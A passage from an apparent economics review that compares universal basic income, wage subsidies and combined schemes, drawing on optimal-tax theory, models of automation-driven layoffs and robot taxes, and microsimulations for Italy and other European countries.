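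The answer is a good objection to a government that pushes everyone into jobs, but the highest basic income is no more neutral than the alternatives in the table. It is best for low-paid people who want to work very little, and it leaves those who want to work 2,000 hours with $17,500 less than the subsidy would. Ronald Dworkin, another philosopher concerned with equality, thought it unfair to force people who work hard to support those who choose not to.

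Germain turned the dispute into an economic model in which the government compensates people for low ability but not for their tastes, and does not prefer paid work to work at home. In the simplest version, the government evens out resources among people in the labour market and, separately, among people who stay at home. Suppose the average worker produces $40,000 and the average person at home produces $15,000 more there than they would with a job. Someone able to produce nothing should then receive $40,000 in the labour market or $15,000 at home. The labour-market payment is $25,000 higher even before Germain counts any loss of work.

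Using data on 29 rich countries, Germain concluded that all of them should raise payments to people in the labour market before spending anything on able-bodied people who stay out of it. On average, they would first have to at least triple the existing safety net. This is evidence against paying everyone, but it only partly supports wage subsidies, because Germain counts unemployed people who are looking for a job as part of the labour market. They would qualify for the higher payments but get nothing from a wage subsidy.

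The estimate also depends on the value of what people do at home, which is hard to measure. Germain inferred limits on it from a survey of the time people save by working from home. Germain accepts one argument for a basic income. Claimants can feel ashamed when officials check whether they are looking for work, and a government that wanted to compensate them for this might pay everyone without checks. It would have to value the harm from this shame at about three times the current safety net, on average. Ghatak and Maniquet (2019), in *Universal Basic Income*, add a practical reason to drop the conditions, which is that the institutions that decide who qualifies are imperfect. In a country whose officials often turn away people who cannot work, it may be acceptable to pay the surfers in order to reach everyone else.

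### Unpaid work that helps other people

Neither Saez nor Germain counts what people without jobs do for others. Kasy argued that a basic income would reward such work, and Dur and Schöttner (2026) develop a formal argument for it in *An Allocative Efficiency Rationale for a Universal Basic Income*. In their model, people divide their time and energy between paid work and "social goods", such as caring for relatives, helping neighbours and volunteering. Social goods benefit people who don't pay for them, so everyone produces too few. The government can't pay for them directly because it can't measure them reliably.

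The government can instead make paid work less attractive by taxing earnings. People then work fewer paid hours and use part of the time saved to help others. If the tax raises more than public services require, the government returns the rest as a basic income, paid equally to everyone. These payments make people a little richer, so they cut their paid hours further. Everyone in the model is identical, so the basic income does not reduce inequality. A wage subsidy would make matters worse in this model because it would draw people away from unpaid work, which they already do too little of.

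In the simplest version, the best tax per hour of paid work is half the benefit that a unit of social goods brings to others, where producing a unit takes about as much effort as an hour of paid work. If that benefit is $4 and the wage is $20 an hour, the tax should be $2 an hour, or 10%. Someone who works 1,600 hours a year then pays $3,200. If public services cost $2,000 per person, everyone gets a basic income of $1,200. If they cost $5,000, everyone instead owes a fixed charge of $1,800 on top of the tax.

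A basic income of $12,000 would need far more. Even if the tax funded no public services, it would have to be $7.50 an hour on those 1,600 hours, so the benefit to others would have to be worth $15. Existing taxes already discourage paid work. At a wage of $20, a 30% tax takes $6 an hour, and the model justifies a higher tax only if the benefit exceeds $12.

Dur and Schöttner expect the case for a basic income to strengthen as wages rise, because the government can then collect more tax from each person. They suggest that this could explain why no country has introduced a basic income on a large scale but some may do so in future. Their result holds under conditions they find plausible, though not in every version of the model. If automation lowers wages, the government collects less and the case weakens. Their argument therefore applies better if machines make workers more productive than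 if machines replace them.

A basic income also goes to people who spend their free time on nothing useful to anyone else. This is consistent with the model, which requires only that some of the extra free time be spent helping others, but the size of the best payment depends on how much time is spent that way.

### The values behind each scheme

Saez suggested working backwards from an actual tax system to the weights that would make it the best one. The same can be done for the three schemes in the cost comparison. After the taxes that fund each scheme, a worker who takes the $16,000 job gains $11,200 under the $12,000 basic income, $28,512 under the 80% subsidy and $18,928 under the combined scheme. The table gives the weight on this worker, *g*₁, that would make each gain optimal under Saez's first formula.

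| Participation elasticity | $12,000 basic income | 80% subsidy | $6,000 and 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.44 | 1.15 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a government that chooses the basic income acts as if a dollar for a full-time worker on $8 an hour were worth 79 cents of public money. That value is hard to defend unless people without work are in much greater need. The combined scheme implies a value of $1.08, and the subsidy alone implies $1.22. If people also change their hours, both the combined scheme and the subsidy alone require higher values to justify them.

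In the table, at an elasticity of 0.25, even small differences in the weight justify very different schemes, because the choice of scheme has little effect on how many people work. At an elasticity of 1, a government would have to value this worker's dollar at $1.44 before the 80% subsidy was the best choice, because each increase in the subsidy would bring many more people into work, and the government would have to subsidise them too.

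The weight on people without work does not appear in the formula, but it affects the result because all the weights must average 1. In the country where 15% of adults have no job and 20% hold the $16,000 job, suppose the remaining 65% have a weight of 0.8. Raising the weight on non-workers from 1.6 to 2 then lowers the weight on the low-paid from 1.2 to 0.9. At an elasticity of 0.5, this changes the policy the formula supports from a subsidy of $10,667 for the job to a tax of $2,667, even though a dollar for someone without work counts for more than a dollar for a low-paid worker in both cases.

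## Economic models in which machines replace workers

Saez's formula assumes that a job is available and models only whether a person will accept it. When a machine can do the same work, the employer also decides whether to hire the person or use the machine. A subsidy to the employer makes the person cheaper relative to the machine, whereas the person receives a basic income with or without the job.

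A basic income changes an employer's choice between workers and machines only if it makes labour more expensive, either because workers hold out for higher pay or because employers fund it through a payroll tax. Economists model what happens when many firms make this choice, and their models give different answers on whether governments should slow automation.

### Layoffs that reduce other firms' sales

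A worker who loses a job spends less, and most of the lost sales fall on businesses other than the former employer. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, build a model around this. An industry has *N* identical firms, and each chooses the share of its tasks to automate, *α*. It keeps automating until

*s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα* = 0

Here *s* is what the firm saves on each task it automates, which is the wage minus the cost of the machine. When a worker loses the pay for that task, the whole industry loses *ℓ* in spending, and this firm's share of the loss is *ℓ*/*N*. The last term, *kα*, is the cost of fitting the machine into the business, which rises as the firm moves on to harder tasks.

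The lost spending is *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*, where *w* is the wage, *λ* is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products and *η* is the share of lost pay that a new job or a benefit replaces. In a numerical example with seven firms, the wage is $12 an hour and the machine costs $3.60, so *s* is $8.40. Workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30% of lost pay, so *ℓ* is $4.20, of which each firm bears 60 cents. If *k* is $12, each firm automates 65% of its tasks. (The proportions come from an illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas.)

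If the seven firms could make a binding agreement, they would count the whole $4.20 and stop automating at 35%. All of them would earn more because they would keep more customers. But a firm that held back alone would give up its own savings and still lose sales because of the other six firms' layoffs. More competition makes this worse. A monopolist would stop at 35%, while firms in an industry with very many competitors would each automate 70%.

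In this model, a basic income does not affect how many tasks a firm chooses to automate. It increases customers' spending, but each firm's share of the extra sales is the same whether it automates 10% of its tasks or 90%, so those sales don't change the gain from automating one more task. A proportional tax on profits doesn't affect the choice either, because it reduces the gains and the costs by the same percentage.

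Wage insurance does enter the condition, because only people who lose pay receive it. It raises *η*, which reduces *ℓ*. If it raised the replaced share from 30% to 60%, *ℓ* would fall to $2.40 and the best joint level of automation would rise to 50%. The excess would shrink from 30 percentage points to 17. Firms would automate slightly more, however, because each layoff would reduce their sales by less.

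A wage subsidy paid to the employer can be added to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's condition, because it lowers the cost of labour and therefore *s*, though they do not test a wage subsidy themselves. The table uses Glasner and Ozimek's formula, which gives a subsidy of $3.20 an hour for a worker earning $12, and assumes that the employer receives the subsidy and the wage stays at $12.

| Policy | Share each firm automates | Best share for all firms together |
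|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income of any size | 65% | 35% |
| Wage insurance that raises *η* to 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Automation tax of $3.60 per hour of work automated | 35% | 35% |
| 80% subsidy ($3.20 an hour) | 38% | 35% |
| Combined scheme with a 40% subsidy ($1.60 an hour) | 52% | 35% |

The combined scheme slows automation exactly half as much as the full subsidy, because the money spent on the basic income doesn't affect the firm's choice. The full subsidy comes close to the ideal level only because of the numbers in this example. For a job at $20 an hour, it would pay nothing and so have no effect. If the basic income pushed the wage up to $13, each firm would automate 73% of its tasks.

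Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer the automation tax, which charges each firm for the sales it costs its rivals. The tax also raises $126 for every 100 hours of work in the example, while the 80% subsidy costs about $197. The subsidy has a practical advantage, because a government can count paid hours more easily than the tasks a firm has automated.

The case for either policy depends on displaced workers losing income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, *η* would be above 1, layoffs would increase spending, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think such moves have been unusual soon after job losses. They limit their conclusion about basic income to the version they model, an equal payment from general revenue, and judge each policy only by its effect on this one problem. Their model has one industry, one period and identical firms. They accept that layoffs are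 not yet large enough to make the effect visible, and say their result identifies a vulnerability, not a present crisis.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also argue, less convincingly, that their simplifications understate the problem. Their basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, but they show in an extension that excess automation shrinks when owners do spend there. The model also assumes that each firm produces the same quantity whether people or machines do the work, so a fall in spending lowers prices but not output. Pay and profits fall in money terms, but each dollar buys more of the industry's products, so the loss to society is smaller than the loss of income suggests.

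### The same incentive from a tax or a subsidy

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, reaches a similar conclusion about the employer's incentive using a model with savings and unequal wealth. Households in the model cannot insure themselves against a loss of skill or pay, so they have to rely on savings. Firms automate until the gain from a little more automation equals its cost. An automation tax raises that cost directly. A subsidy for each unit of paid human work also raises it, because the firm loses the subsidy when it replaces the worker.

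The required subsidy depends on how much work automation removes. If one more unit of automation eliminates two hours of paid work, a subsidy of $3 an hour discourages it as much as a tax of $6 a unit. Bayraktar stresses that this equivalence holds only at the chosen level of automation. At other levels, the subsidy and the tax can differ in their incentives, their effect on the budget and who gains from them.

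In this model, whether a government should want less automation depends on the scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, automation removes low-skilled work, makes old equipment obsolete and makes it harder for workers to gain skills. Long-run consumption falls by 51% compared with no automation. In the optimistic scenario, with larger productivity gains and less disruption, it rises by 18%, and a tax that stopped automation would prevent that gain. Even then, consumption falls by 17% among low-skilled people with little wealth, so they may still need a payment although the economy is growing.

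Much depends on how automation affects workers' skills. When Bayraktar reran the pessimistic scenario with the same amount of automation but assumed that it helped people move into skilled work, consumption was nearly twice as high. Nobody has measured this effect well enough to choose between the two versions, so the scenarios are more useful for showing researchers what to measure than for forecasting.

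Bayraktar also compares ways to pay out the revenue from a modest automation tax in the pessimistic scenario. An equal payment to everyone benefits the average household as much as a 41% rise in consumption would, and a payment proportional to labour income as much as a 34% rise. Most of each gain comes from the reduction in automation, but the equal payment does better because a payment proportional to earnings gives the most to people who already earn a lot. People in this model do not choose their hours, so the comparison leaves out the main argument for a wage subsidy, that it draws people into work.

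Bayraktar ends by sketching a policy closer to a wage subsidy. The government would put a surcharge on unusually high profits from AI and use it to fund a credit similar to the EITC, with more money for workers who have little wealth and work in exposed occupations. The scheme would start when automation seemed to be hurting more than helping. Bayraktar places the United States close to that point, slightly on the harmful side. But this result rests partly on assumed values for AI's effects on exposed workers' pay and on everyone else's, and a modest change to either value reverses it.

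### Taxing robots while people still compete with them

*The AI Layoff Trap* gives lost spending as the reason to discourage automation. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2019) gives a reason that applies even if nobody's spending falls. In its model, robots can replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. A robot tax reduces inequality by raising routine workers' wages and lowering non-routine workers' wages.

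Economists usually advise against taxing equipment, because such a tax leads firms to produce less from the same resources, while an income tax can redistribute money without that waste. This advice assumes that a government can tax different kinds of workers at different rates. Guerreiro and colleagues assume instead that the government sees only what people earn. Under that assumption, a robot tax has an advantage because it changes the pre-tax wages of different kinds of workers, which an income tax cannot do.

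When robots and people both do routine work, the wage for that work equals the price of a robot plus the tax on it. If a robot does an hour of work for $12, a 10% tax raises the hourly wage from $12 to $13.20. When Guerreiro and colleagues limit the government to a simple income tax and a robot tax, the best robot tax can reach 30%, but efficiency and equality are both poor. Adding a fixed payment that guarantees everyone a minimum income improves both.

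With this payment in place, routine workers gradually work less as robots get cheaper, and eventually stop. They then live entirely on the payment and are better off than they would be working under the present American tax system. The best robot tax is then zero, since no routine wages remain for it to protect. This is one of the clearest formal arguments for using two policies together and changing the balance over time, with the government supporting wages while people compete with machines and relying on cash payments once they no longer do.

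The same wage condition suggests how a wage subsidy and a basic income would work, although Guerreiro and colleagues do not test a wage subsidy. If employers received $3 for each hour of routine work, competition would push the wage from $12 to $15, so workers would get the whole subsidy. Any extra hours they worked would replace robots. A basic income would leave the wage at $12. If workers used it to cut their hours, firms would buy more robots to do that work.

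This conclusion depends on robots doing the job exactly as well as people and being available in any number at $12. If robots are a poorer substitute, a drop in the number of applicants would raise wages, and employers might keep part of a subsidy.

### What a basic income does to inequality

Growiec and colleagues would fund a basic income with a tax on capital. In their account, the tax reduces inequality but the payment itself is neutral, because paying everyone the same amount does not change the variance of incomes.

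The claim is true of gaps in dollars. If one person has $10,000 a year and another has $50,000, giving each of them $12,000 leaves them $40,000 apart. But the ratio of their incomes falls from 5 to 2.8. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that other measures, such as the widely used Gini coefficient, would change slightly. Payments this large change the Gini coefficient more than slightly, from 0.33 to 0.24 for these two people.

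More usefully, they compare ways to spend the revenue from a capital tax, and find that paying it out as a basic income reduces inequality more than paying it out as a labour subsidy. If the same $24,000 went to the two people in proportion to their earnings, the poorer would get $4,000 and the richer $20,000. The result depends on the subsidy being proportional to earnings. Glasner and Ozimek's subsidy would give $12,800 to a full-time worker on $8 an hour and nothing to one on $25. This could narrow the gap between workers more than a basic income does, though it would leave out people without jobs.

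A fixed basic income would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, so Growiec and colleagues would link it to income from capital, and Korinek and Juelfs would link it to all non-wage income. What it is linked to makes a large difference if automation holds down pay. Suppose total output doubles from $100 to $200 while total wages stay at $60. Non-wage income then rises from $40 to $140.

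| The basic income is linked to | A $6,000 payment becomes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $6,000 |
| Total wages | $6,000 |
| Total output | $12,000 |
| Income other than wages | $21,000 |

Linking the payment to income other than wages works like insurance, because the payment rises fastest when workers' share of the economy falls. If AI remains a tool and wages keep pace with output, the payment is the same $12,000 under all three links. The drawback is that profits can fall sharply in a recession, so the government would need a reserve or a rule to smooth the payments.

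### Phasing out low-productivity work

Korinek and Juelfs question the previous proposals' assumption that people on low pay should stay in work if possible. They imagine a planner who can assign both work and income and wants to maximize people's total well-being. The planner gives everyone the same income, because an extra dollar is worth the same to each person, but gives more work to people who produce more.

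As machines produce more of society's income, the planner tells some people to stop working. Suppose two people value an hour of free time equally, but one produces $8 in an hour of work and the other produces $40. Society loses much less output when the first person stops working, so the planner has the least productive people stop first and the most productive stop last, if ever.

Higher income from other sources also raises the lowest wage at which a person would take a job. Suppose someone needs $10,000 a year to subsist, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when their income above subsistence doubles. If they receive $15,000 without working, they would take a job that pays at least $8 an hour. If they receive $20,000, their income above subsistence doubles from $5,000 to $10,000, so they would want at least $16. Falling wages and rising payments could therefore end low-paid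 work quite quickly.

Korinek and Juelfs then allow for people who enjoy their jobs. The planner keeps those people in work longer, some indefinitely, even if they produce nothing that anyone would buy. People who are unproductive and unhappy at work stop working first. Korinek and Juelfs cite a Gallup survey in which about 65% of American employees were not engaged in their work, and suggest that these people could give up their jobs for less than their full wage. The survey is weak evidence for this, because a person can be bored by a job and still depend on it for company and a regular day.

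In this model, a subsidy is justified only by benefits of work that workers do not count when they decide whether to take a job. Enjoyment of the job does not qualify, because workers already count it. The uncounted benefits may go to other people, as when steady employment makes a society more stable, or to the workers themselves, if they underestimate how much a routine helps them. If an hour of work brings other people a benefit worth $2, and the worker underestimates its personal value by $1, the best subsidy is $3 an hour. If the commute also imposes $1 of congestion on other drivers, the best subsidy falls to $2. Where the harm to others is greater than the uncounted benefits, the government should tax work instead.

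The evidence on these hidden benefits is mixed. Korinek and Juelfs cite research that links job loss to worse health, family breakdown and poorer school results for workers' children. They also point out that people tend to become happier when they retire. Retired people don't work either, but others think they have earned their leisure, and clubs and customs exist to fill their time. This suggests that some of the harm from unemployment comes from how society treats it, and that this harm might fade if not working became normal. Korinek and Juelfs accept that such a change could take a generation, and that governments may want to support jobs in the meantime.

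The strict rule on subsidies assumes a planner who knows what each person can produce and can move income without weakening anyone's reason to work. Under this planner, low-productivity people end up better off than productive ones, because they have the same income and more free time. A real government sees only earnings, so productive workers could pass themselves off as unproductive, which is the problem Mirrlees studied. In that situation, Saez's formula supports a subsidy even if work has no hidden benefit, provided that low-paid workers have a welfare weight above 1 and people choose only whether to work. Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge that their ideal case ignores such limits, so it is a poor guide to subsidies while most people still need to work.

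Automation might justify a wage subsidy. In an example from *The AI Layoff Trap*, keeping a clerk for one more hour preserves $3.60 of sales at other firms. Neither the clerk nor the employer takes this benefit into account, so it would support a subsidy of $3.60 an hour, the same amount as the automation tax.

Korinek and Juelfs identify another advantage of cash over subsidies. People with other income work less, so employers must raise wages or improve conditions to attract them. The cost of replacing workers with machines still limits wages, so cash would improve pay most in jobs that machines do badly or expensively, such as home care.

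The order in which work ends matters most if automation stalls. A cashier who left work at 45 because machines were about to take over could find it hard to return at 50 if the machines had not done so, especially if the basic income had shrunk. A wage subsidy keeps such people working, which maintains their skills. The argument for phasing out work is therefore strongest when machines clearly produce enough to fund a basic income and the payment is secure. Korinek and Juelfs judge that existing benefits aimed at poor people currently work better than a basic income, and recommend starting with a small basic income that grows automatically.

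### When capital can leave the country

Most of these proposals rely on taxing the owners of machines, who may be able to invest elsewhere. Moutos and Scarth (2003), in *Some Macroeconomic Consequences of Basic Income and Employment Subsidies*, model both payments as funded by a tax on capital, which they define to include highly skilled workers. In the model, firms pay low-skilled workers more than the market requires to get more effort from them, which leaves some people unemployed.

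If capital cannot leave, a basic income moves money from owners to workers and the unemployed without changing wages, effort or unemployment. A subsidy to employers raises both employment and wages, but people work less hard when they know they could easily find another job. Moutos and Scarth find that this loss of effort is large enough to reduce total output. That result depends on their assumption about why firms pay high wages, and it would not apply to jobs in which effort is easy to monitor.

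If capital can move freely, investors demand the same after-tax return that they could earn abroad. They withdraw capital until the pre-tax return rises enough to cover the tax, which leaves workers with less equipment and lower wages. The table applies this condition to an economy with $100 of output, two-thirds of which goes to labour. The government taxes capital income at 20% and pays out the revenue as a basic income, while employment and effort stay the same.

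| | No tax | Capital stays | Capital can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $100.0 | $100.0 | $89.4 |
| Wages | $66.7 | $66.7 | $59.6 |
| Basic income | $0 | $6.7 | $6.0 |
| Total for workers and the unemployed | $66.7 | $73.3 | $65.6 |

If capital is mobile, the people a basic income is meant to help lose slightly more in wages than they receive from it. A wage subsidy with the same funding causes the same loss of investment, but it can recover some of the lost output by creating jobs. In the model, a subsidy worth 10% of the wage cuts the unemployment rate by a tenth, for example from 8% to 7.2%, while a basic income has no effect on unemployment. Capital flight therefore weakens the case for a basic income more than the case for a wage subsidy.

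Moutos and Scarth reach a more optimistic conclusion than this example suggests. They argue that fears about mobile capital may be exaggerated, and that even a tax on perfectly mobile capital can pay for policies that reduce unemployment and raise workers' incomes. Capital is also less mobile in practice than in the table. Data centres need land and electricity, and firms that leave a country cannot take its customers with them. Growiec and colleagues recommend international cooperation on capital taxes, which would make the economy more like the one in the middle column.

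### Which payment each model favours

The best policy in these models depends on whether automation lowers pay, eliminates jobs or shifts demand towards skilled work. Few of the models directly include both a basic income and a wage subsidy, so some entries in the table are inferences from how each model works.

| Model | Falling pay | Job loss | Skill shift | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
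| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | No clear preference | Employer subsidy, if a tax on automation is impractical | Retraining and wage insurance | Displaced workers recover only part of their lost pay |
| Bayraktar | Credit for exposed workers | Employer subsidy or automation tax, but only if automation does net harm | Credit for exposed workers | Whether automation helps or prevents moves into skilled work |
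| Guerreiro and colleagues | Cash, with a robot tax to support wages | Cash alone once automation is complete | Cash, with incentives to change occupation | The government cannot tax the two kinds of worker separately |
| Growiec and colleagues | Basic income | Basic income | Basic income | A labour subsidy grows with earnings |
| Korinek and Juelfs | Cash without a work condition | Basic income | Cash for people with low productivity | The government can redistribute without weakening incentives |
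| Moutos and Scarth | Basic income if capital stays | Employer subsidy | No clear preference | Firms pay high wages to get more effort |

Cash payments are a good response to job loss when the jobs are gone for good, and employer subsidies are a good response when cheaper labour can still save them. A combined scheme covers both cases only if the subsidy reduces employers' labour costs. A subsidy that only tops up workers' pay may raise living standards more than a basic income of the same cost, but it gives firms no reason to keep a worker instead of using a machine.

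These models are less helpful for studying falling pay, which best fits the data on AI so far. Several hold wages fixed or treat low pay as a stage on the way to a world without work. Two of the strongest arguments for cash payments, from Korinek and Juelfs and from Growiec and colleagues, depend mostly on machines being able to do nearly everything. Guerreiro and colleagues come closest to the present situation by modelling machines that lower some people's pay while those people still have jobs. They propose combining a guaranteed payment with a robot tax that raises wages. An employer subsidy could raise wages in a similar way, but at a higher cost to the budget.

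## Simulations that test the combined scheme on household data

A microsimulation is a computer model that applies a proposed tax and benefit rule to a survey sample of real households, using each family's wages, children and other income. Most models of automation, by contrast, describe only a few kinds of worker. Colombino (2015), in *Five Crossroads on the Way to Basic Income*, used microsimulation to compare 30 reforms for Italy, including a basic income, a wage subsidy and both together.

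### How a microsimulation works

Colombino selected 2,955 couples, 366 single women and 291 single men aged 20 to 55 from a 1998 survey, leaving out students, pensioners and disabled people. The survey records hours and pay, and Colombino estimated a likely wage for people without a job.

The next step is to work out what each household would live on at different working hours. A single person has 11 options, from no job to about 80 hours a week, and a couple chooses among 121 pairs of options. The model gives each option a score, *V*, that depends on net income and free time, and the value of free time varies with age and children. A second number, *γ*, reflects how common jobs with those hours are. The probability that a household chooses option *j* is

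*P*(*j*) = exp(*V*ⱼ + *γ*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*V*ₖ + *γ*ₖ)

A statistical procedure finds the preferences that best reproduce the choices in the survey. In a made-up example, a woman can take no job, work 20 hours or work 40 hours, and these options have total scores of 1, 1.2 and 2. The formula gives her a 20% chance of having no job and an average of 27 hours a week. If a basic income and the tax that funds it change the scores to 1.5, 1.5 and 2, her chance of having no job rises to 27% and her average falls to just under 24 hours.

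The estimated model matched the share of married women in the sample who had no paid work, which was 48%. It was less accurate for long hours, predicting that 8.8% of married women worked 41 to 48 hours a week when the actual share was 3.4%.

In the simulation, Colombino then replaced Italy's existing income taxes and benefits with the new rule and recalculated each household's choices. The simulation raises or lowers tax rates until the reform brings in the same net revenue as the 1998 system. If a reform makes more people want to work, the average wage falls until employers offer enough jobs. Colombino assumed that a 1% fall in the wage creates 1% more jobs. Lower wages change people's choices and tax revenue again, so the simulation repeats the calculation until net revenue matches the 1998 level and there are enough jobs for those who want them.

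In the last step, Colombino judged the result by converting each household's well-being, including its free time, into the income that one reference household would need to be equally well off. A fall in working hours therefore does not count as a loss in itself.

### Thirty reforms for Italy

The reforms combine five kinds of support with three payment levels and two kinds of income tax, flat or progressive. The five kinds of support are a basic income, a means-tested top-up that shrinks by a euro for each euro earned, a wage subsidy, the subsidy plus the basic income, and the subsidy plus the top-up. The payment levels are 50%, 75% and 100% of a poverty line set at half the median income. Larger households get more in total but less per person, so a family of four receives twice as much as a person living alone.

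The wage subsidy adds 10% to everyone's pay, however high, so unlike Glasner and Ozimek's it is not aimed at low pay. A worker who earns €16,000 a year gets €1,600 and one who earns €60,000 gets €6,000, although the higher earner pays more of it back in tax. The reform also exempts income below the chosen threshold from tax. Colombino's combined scheme pays half the basic income but keeps the whole 10% subsidy.

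These are the results for the reforms with progressive taxes and a payment level of 75%:

| | Current system | Basic income | Wage subsidy | Combined scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's hours per year | 1,968 | 1,960 | 1,967 | 1,963 |
| Women's hours per year | 973 | 956 | 980 | 969 |
| Households in poverty | 4.23% | 0.04% | 3.63% | 0.90% |
| Top marginal tax rate | 45% | 55% | 47% | 51% |
| Average net household income | €26,292 | €26,232 | €26,676 | €26,496 |
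| Average payment per household | €1,212 | €9,768 | €4,224 | €8,640 |
| Households better off | – | 61% | 72% | 69% |

Hours worked hardly change under either policy. The basic income cuts men's hours by 0.4% and women's by 1.7%, and the subsidy raises women's hours by 0.7%. The policies differ more in their effects on poverty and taxes. The basic income almost ends poverty in the sample but requires a top tax rate ten percentage points higher. The subsidy does little for the poor because so much of it goes to people on ordinary and high pay.

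The combined scheme falls about midway between the other two on working hours and the top tax rate. It does much better on poverty than the midpoint of 1.84%, because the first few thousand euros of a basic income lift most poor households over the poverty line and the rest of the payment does little to reduce poverty further.

Colombino also simulated a smaller basic income, at 50% of the poverty line, without a subsidy. It requires the same 51% top tax rate as the combined scheme and leaves fewer households in poverty, 0.52% against 0.90%. Men work the same hours under both, but under the smaller basic income women work four hours a year less and the average household has €108 a year less to spend. The subsidy therefore slightly increases work and income, but also slightly increases poverty.

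### Why the ranking depends on the measure

Colombino ranked the 30 reforms and the current system by four measures of social welfare. The first, the utilitarian measure, is average well-being, regardless of how it is distributed. The second multiplies that average by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone is equally well off to 1 when one household has everything. The third is the average × (1 − Gini − poverty rate), where the poverty rate is the share of households in poverty. The fourth replaces the poverty rate with the poverty gap, which also reflects how far poor households are below the poverty line. The table gives the ranks, out of 31, of the same three reforms.

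| Measure | Basic income | Wage subsidy | Combined scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average well-being | 13th | 1st | 3rd |
| Adjusted for inequality | 3rd | 4th | 1st |
| Adjusted for inequality and the poverty rate | 3rd | 25th | 12th |
| Adjusted for inequality and the poverty gap | 2nd | 29th | 25th |

A basic income also comes first on both measures that include poverty, but at 100% of the poverty line.

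The subsidy scores highest on average well-being because it encourages work and needs lower tax rates than the basic income. On the second measure, which also counts inequality, the combined scheme scores slightly higher than the subsidy. Colombino estimated how much each feature of a reform contributed to its score, and found that a wage subsidy raised average well-being by about 0.016% and reduced the equality part of the second measure by about 0.013%. Because these differences are so small, minor design changes can alter the ranking. Raising the payment level from 75% to 100% of the poverty line moves the combined scheme from 1st place to 24th.

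Poverty has far more influence on the third measure. If average well-being is €30,000 and the Gini coefficient is 0.20, cutting the poverty rate from 4.23% to 0.04% raises the score from about €22,730 to €23,990, or 5.5%. No difference in working hours in these simulations changes the score by nearly as much, so a full basic income scores highest. Anyone who prefers the combined scheme on this evidence must care about inequality but give poverty no extra weight.

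The combined scheme's 25th place on the fourth measure is puzzling. It ranks below several pure wage subsidies that leave four to five times as many households in poverty, even though it beats them on the measure that adjusts only for inequality. Colombino recalculated the balanced budget for each measure, which changes the results slightly, but the published results do not explain so large a drop.

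The combined scheme may also have a design flaw. Under the formula in the study's appendix, a person pays no tax on earnings up to a threshold but pays tax on all their earnings once they pass it, so someone just above the threshold would be worse off than someone just below. This may be a misprint, since the subsidy-only scheme taxes only earnings above the threshold. If the simulation used the formula as printed, a combined scheme without this jump in tax could do better.

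### When robots take a tenth of the jobs

In *The “Robot Economy” and Optimal Tax-Transfer Reforms*, Colombino and Islam (2022) simulate automation, which the Italian study does not. They use 2015 data for France, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg. In their "Jobless Economy", employers offer 10% fewer jobs at any given wage. In their "Polarized Economy", the number of jobs falls by 10% for people paid up to the median wage and rises by 10% for people paid more.

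They did not compare ready-made reforms. Their computer searched for the best rule of the form

*C* = *τ*₀√*H* + *τ*₁*X* + *τ*₂*X*² + *τ*₃*X*³ + *τ*₄*X*⁴

Here *X* is a household's monthly taxable income, *C* is what it has after taxes and payments, and *H* is the number of people in it. The first coefficient, *τ*₀, is the basic income of a person living alone. The marginal tax rate on the first euro is 1 − *τ*₁. If the last three coefficients are close to zero, the rate stays the same as income rises and the rule is a basic income with a flat tax.

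The search ended close to that rule in France, Germany and Italy. The table gives the monthly basic income for a single person and the tax rate on the first euro.

| | Today's labour market | 10% fewer jobs | Fewer low-skill, more high-skill jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | €269, 15% | €252, 18% | €297, 8% |
| Germany | €643, 36% | €586, 38% | €587, 38% |
| Italy | €312, 37% | €241, 39% | €269, 29% |
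| Luxembourg | €1,533, 70% | €1,466, 72% | €1,464, 70% |

In France, the last three coefficients change the tax rate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point at an income of €3,000 a month. Luxembourg's rule, by contrast, takes 70 cents of the first euro and gradually less of later ones, much like a means-tested benefit.

When jobs become scarcer, the best basic income falls in all four countries, by 23% in Italy. Lower pay yields less tax, but the government still has to raise the same revenue, so it may not be able to afford the same payment. This finding qualifies Colombino's earlier argument (2015) that a recession would strengthen the case for a basic income over means-tested benefits because the gross cost of a basic income does not rise when people lose earnings.

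### Poverty under the "optimal" rule

The poverty gap reflects both how many households are poor and how far they fall below the poverty line. The best rule lowers it in three of the four countries but raises it in France.

| Poverty gap | Today: current system | Today: best rule | 10% fewer jobs: current system | 10% fewer jobs: best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3.8% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
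| Germany | 6.2% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| Italy | 18.9% | 11.1% | 19.0% | 15.3% |
| Luxembourg | 4.4% | 1.0% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

In France, the new rule replaces a system that Colombino and Islam approximate as a guarantee of about €600 a month and a tax rate of 48% on the lowest incomes. Cutting the guarantee to €269 and the tax rate to 15% encourages people to work. Employment rises from 92.0% to 93.7% and average household income rises by €197 a month, but people with little or no income lose support.

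The rule still ranks best because the measure of welfare puts little weight on inequality. Under this measure, an extra euro is worth only roughly 15% more to one household than to another with twice the income. In Saez's main simulations, it was worth twice as much to the poorer household. *Combining microsimulation and optimization to identify optimal universalistic tax-transfer rules*, a companion study of six countries by Colombino and Islam, repeats the search with different weights on inequality. Doubling the weight raises the French basic income to €592, close to the current guarantee, and the tax rate to 30%. But by that standard the new rule is slightly worse than the existing system. The search can miss the better system because it covers only rules that fit the formula, and France's actual system does not fit it.

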